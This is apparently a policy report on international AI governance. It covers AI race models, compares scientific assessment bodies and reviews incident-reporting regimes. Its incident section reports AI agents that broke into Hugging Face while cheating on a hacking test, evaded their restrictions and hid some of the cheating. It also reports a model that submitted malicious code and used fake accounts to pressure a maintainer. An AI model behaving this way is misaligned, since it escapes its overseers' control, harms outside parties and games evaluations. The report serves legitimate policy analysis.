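Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on the more advanced firm's technology. The risk ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and find it best to stop too.

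A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay in noticing is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, because neither would gain by stopping alone. In one numerical example, the critical delay is 15 years, if we read the discount rate of 10 per cent as an annual rate. The example assumes a technology so dangerous that continued racing would bring disaster within about a year on average. With a less dangerous technology, the critical delay is shorter.

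Faster detection doesn't always help when the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, two willing firms can still stop at an agreed moment, because waiting to check on the rival would take too long. If it takes less time than that, each prefers to keep going until it can confirm that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about seven months, because a firm that stops first can then expect a quick response.

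The exact numbers mean little because they come from parameters chosen to illustrate the theory. In practice, a modest improvement in monitoring could break an informal understanding without making a verified agreement possible.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms keep their newest AI models internal for a time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the firms can develop their AI models at the same pace or race ahead. A firm that breaks an understanding to keep to that pace gains a lead before anyone notices. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and AI models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of development at full speed.

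Whether the understanding survives depends on how dangerous racing is. The firms race when the danger is low, even if models stay hidden only briefly, and can hold back when it is high, even if models stay hidden for a long time. At intermediate levels, they can hold back only if models stay hidden for a short enough time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, could shorten this period. In this setting, information about a rival's internal models makes a race less likely because each side knows the other would catch any attempt to pull ahead.

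These results don't contradict the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which states choose once and cannot respond to each other's choices. When rivals can respond to each other over time, being visible has a second effect, since a state that speeds up can expect its rival to follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognised this limitation and noted that information may play a different role where agreements are possible.

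### Learning about the danger itself

Governments may also learn that the technology is more or less dangerous than they thought. Most models of races assume that both sides already know how dangerous it is. Still, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the average damage from a disaster rises, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same, whatever the states know about each other. This suggests that evidence of greater danger might make a race safer even between close rivals, who would be alarmed by a comparison of their capabilities.

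In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) focus on the harm a catastrophe would cause. In their model, two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from a catastrophe can outweigh the value of winning, so a state may prefer a rival's safe victory to racing and risking catastrophe.

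Whether states race or pause depends on how much harm each believes a loss of control would cause. If both expect little harm, they race, and this is most likely when their capabilities are nearly equal. If both expect very great harm, they pause without needing an agreement. In between, under some conditions each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, and under others the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing despite the risk.

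In this model the states don't learn anything, because the perceived cost is a fixed number. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising in reality, citing open letters, expert statements and opinion polls, but these are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. The narrower conclusion, that a pause can be in a state's own interest if it fears disaster enough, does not depend on the polls.

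A developer often discovers a danger by building a system that can do something new, so it is hard to share information about the danger without revealing the capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) analyses the case of a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn others, who then strengthen their defences. The warning also reveals the laboratory's progress to a rival, which may make its next investment sooner. If the evidence points to a strong enough competitive threat, some warnings cause the rival to speed up even though they prove that the danger is real.

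In the model, paying developers to report dangers produces more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to cause the rival to accelerate. A narrower confidential channel alongside the public one can greatly reduce this reaction. If a laboratory's only reason to warn others is to reduce the risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings lower the expected risk overall in the model, despite the acceleration they cause. This result does not cover warnings from a laboratory that also hopes to impress investors or frighten a competitor.

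Sharing ways to make a technology safer may also have a drawback, so the common assumption that it is always harmless calls for caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may lead them to deploy more, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Some people similarly drive faster in safer cars.

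### Implications for the choice of venue

None of these models includes an international institution, and all except the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman have only two competitors. Any conclusions about venues are therefore inferences from the models. They also assume that states can believe what they learn, which is far from certain between the United States and China.

The models give little support to a general rule that more transparency is safer, but they offer some support for treating evidence about danger differently from comparisons of strength. A report on how AI systems fail, or on how people misuse them, gives every reader a reason for caution and needn't rank anyone. A universal body is well suited to publishing such evidence, because the evidence can do the most good when every competitor accepts it. A public ranking of countries by their best unreleased AI systems would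 be riskier, particularly if it showed that two countries were almost level.

Outsiders can already compare the two countries' public models, so further disclosure would mainly reveal how far each side's private models are ahead of its public ones. This might calm both governments if it showed a wide gap between the countries, or alarm them if it showed almost none. Neither government can know which reaction its disclosure will cause until it has seen the other's information.

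A trusted intermediary would not solve this problem by collecting both states' test results in confidence and announcing the gap only when it was wide enough to be calming. Each state would soon understand that no announcement meant a close race, and the silence would alarm them almost as much as the figures. An intermediary could avoid this only by following a rule that did not depend on the size of the gap, such as reporting on each side's safety practices and never on its capabilities.

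For warnings about specific dangers, the argument favours a small group or a bilateral channel, because fewer competitors then learn of the sender's progress. But these channels leave out most of the world's states, which are not racing and so do not appear in models containing only competitors. Those states would suffer from a disaster and could use a warning to protect themselves. Kenya's government, for example, can repair its networks if it learns of a new hacking ability, and it has no frontier programme to accelerate. One compromise would be to tell many governments what to repair and only a few how the developer found the weakness.

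Mutual restraint requires fast and repeated information about what the other side is doing. A body that reports once a year would reveal a change in a rival's conduct about six months late on average, even if it needed no time to write the report. A group that leaves out one of the two main competitors could not give each side information about the other. National monitoring can track the construction of data centres, but it can't show whether a company has slowed the development of a model inside one. If the United States and China wanted to coordinate the pace of their development, they would need inspectors, evaluators or some other source inside the companies on both sides, and reports that reached both governments within weeks or months.

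## Whether one body can be inclusive, fast and well informed

International scientific assessments rarely reach governments within weeks or months. The best known, by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the climate panel), takes five to seven years per cycle. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slowest rate the Scientific Panel gives, it will grow more than a thousandfold in six years. An AI assessment that took as long as the climate panel's would be out of date long before it appeared. But the climate panel's slow process makes the summaries of its reports hard for governments to disown, because representatives of 195 governments approve each one line by line.

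### What a single body would have to give up

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single institution could produce an assessment of AI that was rigorous, up to date and acceptable worldwide. The paper grew out of an expert workshop in July 2024, and its 24 authors did not necessarily agree with every point.

They saw a conflict between wide membership and speed. Officials who help draft a report are more likely to accept its findings, but they slow the work and may weaken conclusions that their governments dislike. The danger is greatest where the science is least certain, as when authors have to say how likely a future scenario is. Critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

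Choosing the report's subject creates a similar problem. Many poorer countries, China and France worry about missing AI's economic benefits, so a report only about the dangers of advanced systems may not interest them. A broader report would give governments more to argue about, and Britain and the United States might complain that it neglected the dangers. Ireland's adviser on an early version of the Safety Report objected in writing that its tone was "excessively negative".

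The choice of evidence is also difficult. The climate panel relies on peer-reviewed research, but much important work on AI appears without peer review because its authors want to publish quickly. Companies often hold the newest facts about what AI systems can do in their own files. An assessment needs this material to be up to date, but it has to allow for companies choosing what to share. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive parts and pass on the rest.

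### Two linked reports

They proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one on the benefits and risks of AI every few years, produced jointly by scientists and government representatives, as at the climate panel. Independent scientists would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would not edit the answers.

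The UN would formally request the annual report as a source for its own report, and the two teams could share advisers and attend each other's meetings. Pouget and colleagues warned against linking them more tightly. If the scientists had to wait for the diplomats, the annual report would take longer to produce. If the UN relied on the annual report alone, states that had no part in writing it might reject both reports.

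They found no ideal host for the annual report. The network of government testing institutes had few members, most of them wealthy and friendly with one another. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, had long produced yearly technical reports but was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was less politically contentious but depended on project funding. They advised Britain to keep running the existing report until something better was ready.

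### What governments built

Two reports now exist. The UN's comes from its Scientific Panel, which reports every year without governments helping to write the text or approving it. Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different kind of UN report. They warned that a scientist-led process inside the UN might dilute the content on risk and still not win the acceptance that comes from involving governments.

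The first of these fears has not come true. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, made the opposite complaint, that the Panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms existing systems cause. It is too early to judge the fear about acceptance, because the General Assembly voted for the Panel's members but no government has had to endorse what they wrote.

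The Safety Report is much closer to the independent report in the proposal. Its mandate comes from the 2023 Bletchley summit, and it aims to give governments a shared scientific account of advanced AI without recommending policies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, is limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the Scientific Panel. It leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered.

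More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including over 30 writers. The report lists advisers from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, who gave only technical feedback. China is on the list, but the United States, which took part in the Bletchley summit, is not. The report still has no permanent international host. Its secretariat consists of staff from Britain's AISI and from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal with which Bengio is affiliated.

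### Three assessments compared

| | Climate panel | Scientific Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | Five to seven years | One year | One year, with shorter updates between editions |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair and the writing team |
| Who chooses the authors | An elected scientific bureau, from nominations by governments and other organisations | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The chair, whom the British government chose |
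| Access to unpublished data | Little, since it relies on peer-reviewed research | No right to any, but members may consult outside experts | No formal channel for company secrets |
| Industry ties | Authors disclose their interests in confidence to a standing committee | Four members work mainly for large US technology companies | 18 companies reviewed a draft |

The three differ widely in speed and in the role of governments, but hardly at all in access to secrets. The Scientific Panel has shown that a body with members from every region can report quickly if governments give up the right to approve the text. But neither the Panel nor the Safety Report, despite its independence from governments, gained any right to see a company's unreleased models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the Safety Report. Their staff could point out mistakes but had no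 duty to reveal anything, and Bengio and colleagues decided which comments to accept.

Speed also reduced accuracy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting, in March 2026. The report's summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the main text gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent compared with 1940, and only for the United States. The several rounds of review in a climate assessment would probably catch this small error.

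Even a yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues released their report in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. They wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematical problems that require novel insight. By November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a government still relying on the report would have badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

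Both AI bodies publish shorter papers to keep up with the field. The Safety Report's team released two "Key Updates" in October and November 2025 because AI was moving too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The Scientific Panel publishes thematic briefs and plans its next annual report for the UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

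### The dispute over the Scientific Panel's independence

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link for guiding the Panel's administration and a greater say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions carry risks, since scientists who answer to governments may lose credibility, and officials may not use reports by scientists who are cut off from governments.

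Almost everyone wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies, and the rules on conflicts of interest became stricter during the talks. In June 2025, a United Nations draft of the founding resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but the next draft required it. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and Oweke doubts that the Panel can fully escape their influence. These members may also understand frontier AI better than most outsiders do, so excluding them could have left the Panel less well informed.

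Governments were also wary of the UN. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for shrinking donations, and some lobby governments to enlarge their own mandates. Member states therefore wanted the UN to provide only practical support, preferably from several agencies rather than the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office coordinates the secretariat, but the rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO and the human rights office. The staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

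The founding resolution left a larger gap, because it did not explain how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. At the climate panel, a plenary of all member states decides how authors prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. According to Oweke, the resolution was vague because governments failed to agree on anything more detailed. The Panel's leaders had to devise the rules while applying them, with 40 experts who meet mostly online, most of whom have little experience of UN politics.

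The UN Foundation's meeting summary of February 2026 called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members that month, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

Tucker and colleagues found no such account in the preliminary report. It names the Panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, but gives no amounts or conditions and does not include the members' declarations of interest. The critics stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. They want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules for members to withdraw from a discussion. They also want donors to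 pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect one government's money with a particular finding.

By this standard, the climate panel also falls short in one respect, because it keeps its authors' disclosures confidential. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The climate panel does have the advantage of a committee that reviews the disclosures, and the AI Panel could set up a similar one without changing its founding resolution.

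Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a middle way during the negotiations. A council of 40 elected states would have approved the annual report by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. The same majority could have changed the scientists' wording, and any council member could have added a dissenting footnote. The expert committee would have excluded current employees of companies and governments, with separate councils to hear from industry and civil society.

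This design would have given governments more reason to feel that the report was theirs, and a state that disliked one finding could have said so without rejecting the rest. But governments would also have voted on the science every year. A large enough coalition could have softened a finding about its members' own companies, and 14 states voting together could have blocked the whole report. Governments have less influence over the panel they chose instead, though they can also ignore it more easily.

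### How each assessment expresses uncertainty

A minister who reads that an outcome is "likely" may take it to mean a 55 per cent chance or a 95 per cent chance. The climate panel therefore gives such words fixed meanings. In its reports, "likely" means an assessed probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent.

In 2021, for example, they assessed how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. They judged a rise of 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius likely and a rise of 2 to 5 degrees very likely. A government planning sea defences can work out that they put the chance of a result outside the narrower range at up to about one in three, and outside the wider range at up to one in ten. They also rate their confidence separately, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

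In the two AI reports, words like "likely" and "plausible" have no fixed numerical meaning. The Scientific Panel's main statement about disagreement is a disclaimer at the front, which describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can't tell how many members disagreed, or about what. Tucker and colleagues argue that this defeats part of the Panel's purpose, which is to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement. They recommend presenting competing views side by side, with calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is for each.

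The criticism is a little too sweeping. The Panel sets out rival forecasts of economic growth and lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. But that list comes near the end of the report, far from many of the claims it qualifies.

Bengio and colleagues discuss gaps in the evidence next to the findings they affect. They also put an asterisk beside many citations of work by AI companies, so readers can see when a claim about a product comes from its maker. The Scientific Panel cites company documents too, including Anthropic's account of its own Mythos model, but does not mark them in its reference list.

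The Safety Report also includes numerical forecasts of the chance that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20 per cent, and generalists with a strong record of prediction gave it 8 per cent. A phrase such as "some experts expect" would have hidden this disagreement.

Mistakes are also easier to find in a numerical forecast than in a prediction of "major progress". Experts in another study gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would answer 75 per cent of a set of FrontierMath problems correctly by 2030. Five months after Bengio and colleagues published the forecast, the Scientific Panel reported a best FrontierMath score of 88 per cent. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, but the forecast now looks far too cautious.

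Calibrated terms would not suit every claim about AI. Climate scientists can estimate probabilities from physical models and long records, but many questions about AI concern systems that nobody has built. A precise probability for such a question would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The climate panel's separate rating of confidence would be easier to adopt, because authors would only have to judge the evidence they already have.

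### One claim in both reports

Both AI reports use the same study by METR to show how quickly AI agents are improving. METR measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then found the task length at which AI agents succeed at a given rate.

The Scientific Panel's summary says that this length has been doubling every four to seven months and that, if the trend continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The range reflects two doubling times shown in a graph later in the report, 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months since October 2024. Neither the summary nor the text beside the graph gives the success rate.

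Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months, and they give the success rate. In late 2025, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes. The first length is nearly five times the second. If both double every seven months, a government that confused them would misjudge when AI could do a given job by about 16 months.

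The Safety Report also has more caveats. Even an 80 per cent success rate is probably too low for many workplaces to leave an agent unsupervised, and the test tasks are tidier than real work, where instructions are incomplete and several people or systems have to coordinate. But its single doubling time gives less warning that progress may have sped up. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that the length of tasks that systems complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That is a doubling every four and a half months or less.

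A long forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If task length starts at half an hour at the end of 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 58 hours by the end of 2029. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Bengio and colleagues used the slower rate when they projected tasks of several days by 2030. The Panel gave readers the wider range but did not explain how much it affected the forecast.

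The two bodies also gave different warnings about the test of AI research engineering, in which agents beat humans only on the shorter tasks. The Panel warns that the result understates what newer models can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that it ignores obstacles in real research, such as unclear goals and long waits for results. Both warnings are reasonable, but a reader who saw only the Panel's would rate AI agents more highly than a reader who saw only the other.

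### Dividing the work among several bodies

Since no single assessment does everything well, governments could give each task to the body best suited to it. In their Carnegie paper predicting overlapping institutions, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expected AI governance to develop in roughly this way. Some of this division already exists, among bodies that don't have to meet every demand placed on a universal one. The two panels review published science, the Evaluation Network improves testing methods, and national computer emergency teams exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

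Having several bodies also protects governments if one fails. The General Assembly may reconsider the Scientific Panel's terms from September 2027, and a future British government could stop supporting the Safety Report. Neither decision would leave the world without an international assessment.

One objection is that the bodies repeat each other's work. Both cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, employment and loss of control over AI. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the idea of an "evidence dilemma".

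This overlap makes coordination easier, as Pouget and colleagues hoped when they suggested sharing advisers, but it also makes agreement between the reports weaker confirmation than it appears. A finance ministry that found the same doubling time in both might think two groups of scientists had established it separately, when both had read METR's study. The duplication is hardest on small governments, because the same few officials have to read every report and attend every meeting.

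Another objection is that states can choose the venue that suits them and ignore the others. The United States belongs to the Evaluation Network but opposed the Scientific Panel's appointment and is not on the Safety Report's list of advisers. China voted for the Panel and nominated an adviser to the Safety Report but does not belong to the Network. A government that dislikes one body's finding can say it recognises only another body.

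A single body would not necessarily solve this problem, because a state that now avoids one venue could avoid that body too. The United States would probably have stayed out of a universal panel even if the Evaluation Network had not existed. Having a choice of bodies does more harm when a state uses a weak one as an excuse to avoid a stronger one, but so far none of them can require much of any state.

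The two panels could reduce the duplication without merging. The UN could formally ask the Safety Report's team for its findings on advanced AI, as Pouget and colleagues proposed. The Scientific Panel could then spend more time on the subjects the Safety Report has dropped, and on languages and countries that most research neglects. It would still need enough expertise of its own to question the findings it received, particularly while the same person helps lead both.

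## Where warnings about AI accidents have been shared

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. Both companies have since published dates, so readers can trace how news of the breach passed from one recipient to the next. Little of that news went through the international venues described so far.

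### How the news spread

OpenAI did not share an early warning sign outside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. The company repaired the affected system and resumed the tests.

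Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and, on 16 July, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which advised users to replace their access tokens. The company knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent used or who was running it.

OpenAI did not recognise the attacker as its own until four days later. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, which they connected with Hugging Face the next day. They told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

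| Date in 2026 | Who learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | It saw agents getting around their restrictions |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face, then law enforcement | Hugging Face's own monitoring, then its report |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face's disclosure, which could not name the source |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff | An internal alert |
| 20–21 July | Hugging Face, then the public | OpenAI's notice, then its announcement |
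| 26 August | The public | Detailed reports by OpenAI and outside investigators |
| 21 September | All UN member states | The Scientific Panel's brief |

Hugging Face gave its warning quickly but did not know whom to warn. The agents were still extending their access inside OpenAI between 16 and 19 July. A government that received the same warning could have asked every large developer whether its tests had affected Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no power to demand that information itself.

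Some warnings were passed on because computer security already had customs for sharing them. By 8 July OpenAI had told a software supplier about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had used, and it later contacted other services where the agents had entered accounts. There is no similar custom for telling a government that an AI developer's agents are evading the developer's controls.

OpenAI took longer to release details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation the same day.

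One intergovernmental organisation, the OECD, did record the breach in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is dated 25 July. But an AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so it contained only information that government officials might already have read in the news.

### The breach under European and Californian law

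OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but Californian officials believed the company did not have to report it to them, because the EU and Californian laws define a serious incident differently.

SB 53 lists four kinds of incident that a developer must report. Two require a death or a physical injury. A third requires catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state took the view that the breach did not meet this last definition, though one could argue that it did, because the agents tried to hide some of their cheating.

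OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The state could also seek information through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By 16 November he had sued the company, blaming the breach on its lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can demand more information than a reporting form, but this one came more than two months after the breach, and only because the breach was already public.

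The EU's definition is broader, but its limits are unclear. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One likely difficulty is that an internal research model did most of the damage, whereas the EU's duties apply to models on its market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacking, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches.

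Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company must report it, which leaves much to the company's own judgement.

In another case, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website in May. The incident was publicly reported in early September, more than three months later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). A spokesman for the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report.

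### The Scientific Panel's brief

The Scientific Panel devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the breach. It released an unedited version on 21 September so that world leaders gathering in New York could read it. The Panel says it drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. All of these were public, so the brief appears to contain no unpublished information about the breach. A ministry with a few specialists could have read the main documents on 26 August.

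The Panel interpreted them in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which draws two lessons. The immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The second, which the Panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it points out that stopping these agents does not prove that humans could stop more capable ones.

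It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is a strong argument for sharing incident reports, and it applies even to the United States. But the Panel can find patterns only in incidents that others have published.

The brief came 26 days after the detailed reports, which is fast for 40 experts from every region. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) carried the findings the same day, so China's state news agency was repeating a warning from a body with American members. But the brief came too late to serve as an alarm, because Hugging Face had closed the holes in its systems two months earlier.

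In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to calling the agents' behavior a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents' goals did not match their developers'. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak limits, that anyone should have expected the result, and that calling this misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which doesn't require settling a scientific dispute about catastrophic risk.

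They are right that the choice of explanation matters, because it decides whether governments look for better training methods or for someone to hold liable. But the Panel did say that OpenAI had neglected basic security, and it discussed both liability and the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can be negligent in containing an agent whose training has made it dangerous.

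### An accident in a government test

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. Because AISI ran the test, the UK government had direct access to the evidence and did not need Anthropic's permission to look for it. AISI made the incident public, and in October both it and Anthropic published investigations.

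The case supports testing by governments, because AISI could replay the scenario to see what had gone wrong. It also exposes a gap in reporting laws, which mainly bind developers, whereas a state institute was responsible for the conditions of this test. Other governments learned of the accident because AISI chose to publish it, and the July breach became known because Hugging Face chose to do the same.

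### GovAI's diagnosis

GovAI observed in its September brief that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims of the incidents and government evaluators. This list does not include mandatory reports, although several jurisdictions require them. GovAI concludes that the rules do not reliably reveal incidents or ensure that other developers learn from them, and it recommends seven changes.

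Two changes would widen developers' duty to report, by covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The security incident of 5 July might then have qualified. A 15-day deadline like California's would have expired on 20 July, long after the agents had entered Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 8 July, two days before they began using Hugging Face accounts. Even the shorter deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the danger in what its earlier team had seen.

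GovAI makes three further recommendations for improving the evidence: more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, rules on what data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. Tracing would have mattered most in July, when Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 attacker actions but still could not tell whose agent it was. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but under an arrangement with OpenAI. GovAI considers the recent voluntary investigations useful but too limited in scope.

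After a report, developers would have to plan repairs, show that they had made them and share the lessons across the industry. Governments would also pilot a "safe harbor", which protects a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. California's lawsuit shows why companies might want this protection.

A duty to report near misses could also overwhelm the officials who receive the reports. Agents often look for shortcuts in training, and OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the breach. If every attempt counted, a regulator might receive thousands of reports a week and miss the important one. The definition of a near miss would have to be limited to particular acts, such as leaving a test environment or entering another organisation's system.

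GovAI's recommendations, written for US states and the EU, would give regulators there better information, but governments elsewhere would still depend on those regulators to share it.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Interested countries and other parties would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share about each. They would then work out how to collect and exchange that information securely, and would consider a wider system only after learning what worked.

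Wong wanted the pilot to cover near misses, including cases too minor for existing laws. He also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures. Including reports from outside the developers is the most valuable part of the proposal. A system that accepted reports from users and victims could have circulated Hugging Face's warning on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

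The pilot would start with volunteers, and neither the United States nor China signed the September declaration that led to the meeting. Participants might therefore learn much more about how AI fails in their own hospitals and banks than about what happens inside the leading developers. Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the practical work and build on existing efforts. Participants could base their categories on the common framework for reporting AI incidents that the OECD published in 2025.

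No list of participants or starting date had appeared publicly by early December. The Paris Call's promise of alerts and Guterres's appeal for openness about near misses followed in November, but neither names an office to receive the reports.

### Three older systems

Wong compared his pilot project to international aviation, and the Scientific Panel's brief also reviews nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible models. People in all three fields have exchanged warnings across borders for decades.

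| System | What triggers a report | Who takes part | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | About 130 parties, mostly states | Follow-up information that the reporting state gives in confidence |
| International aviation rules on accident investigation | An accident, or a serious incident that nearly became one | The 193 members of the International Civil Aviation Organization | Witness statements, cockpit recordings and similar records, with limited exceptions |
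| Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST (1990) | A team's own judgement that others need to know | Several hundred teams from governments, companies and universities | Whatever the sender marks as restricted |

### Nuclear accidents

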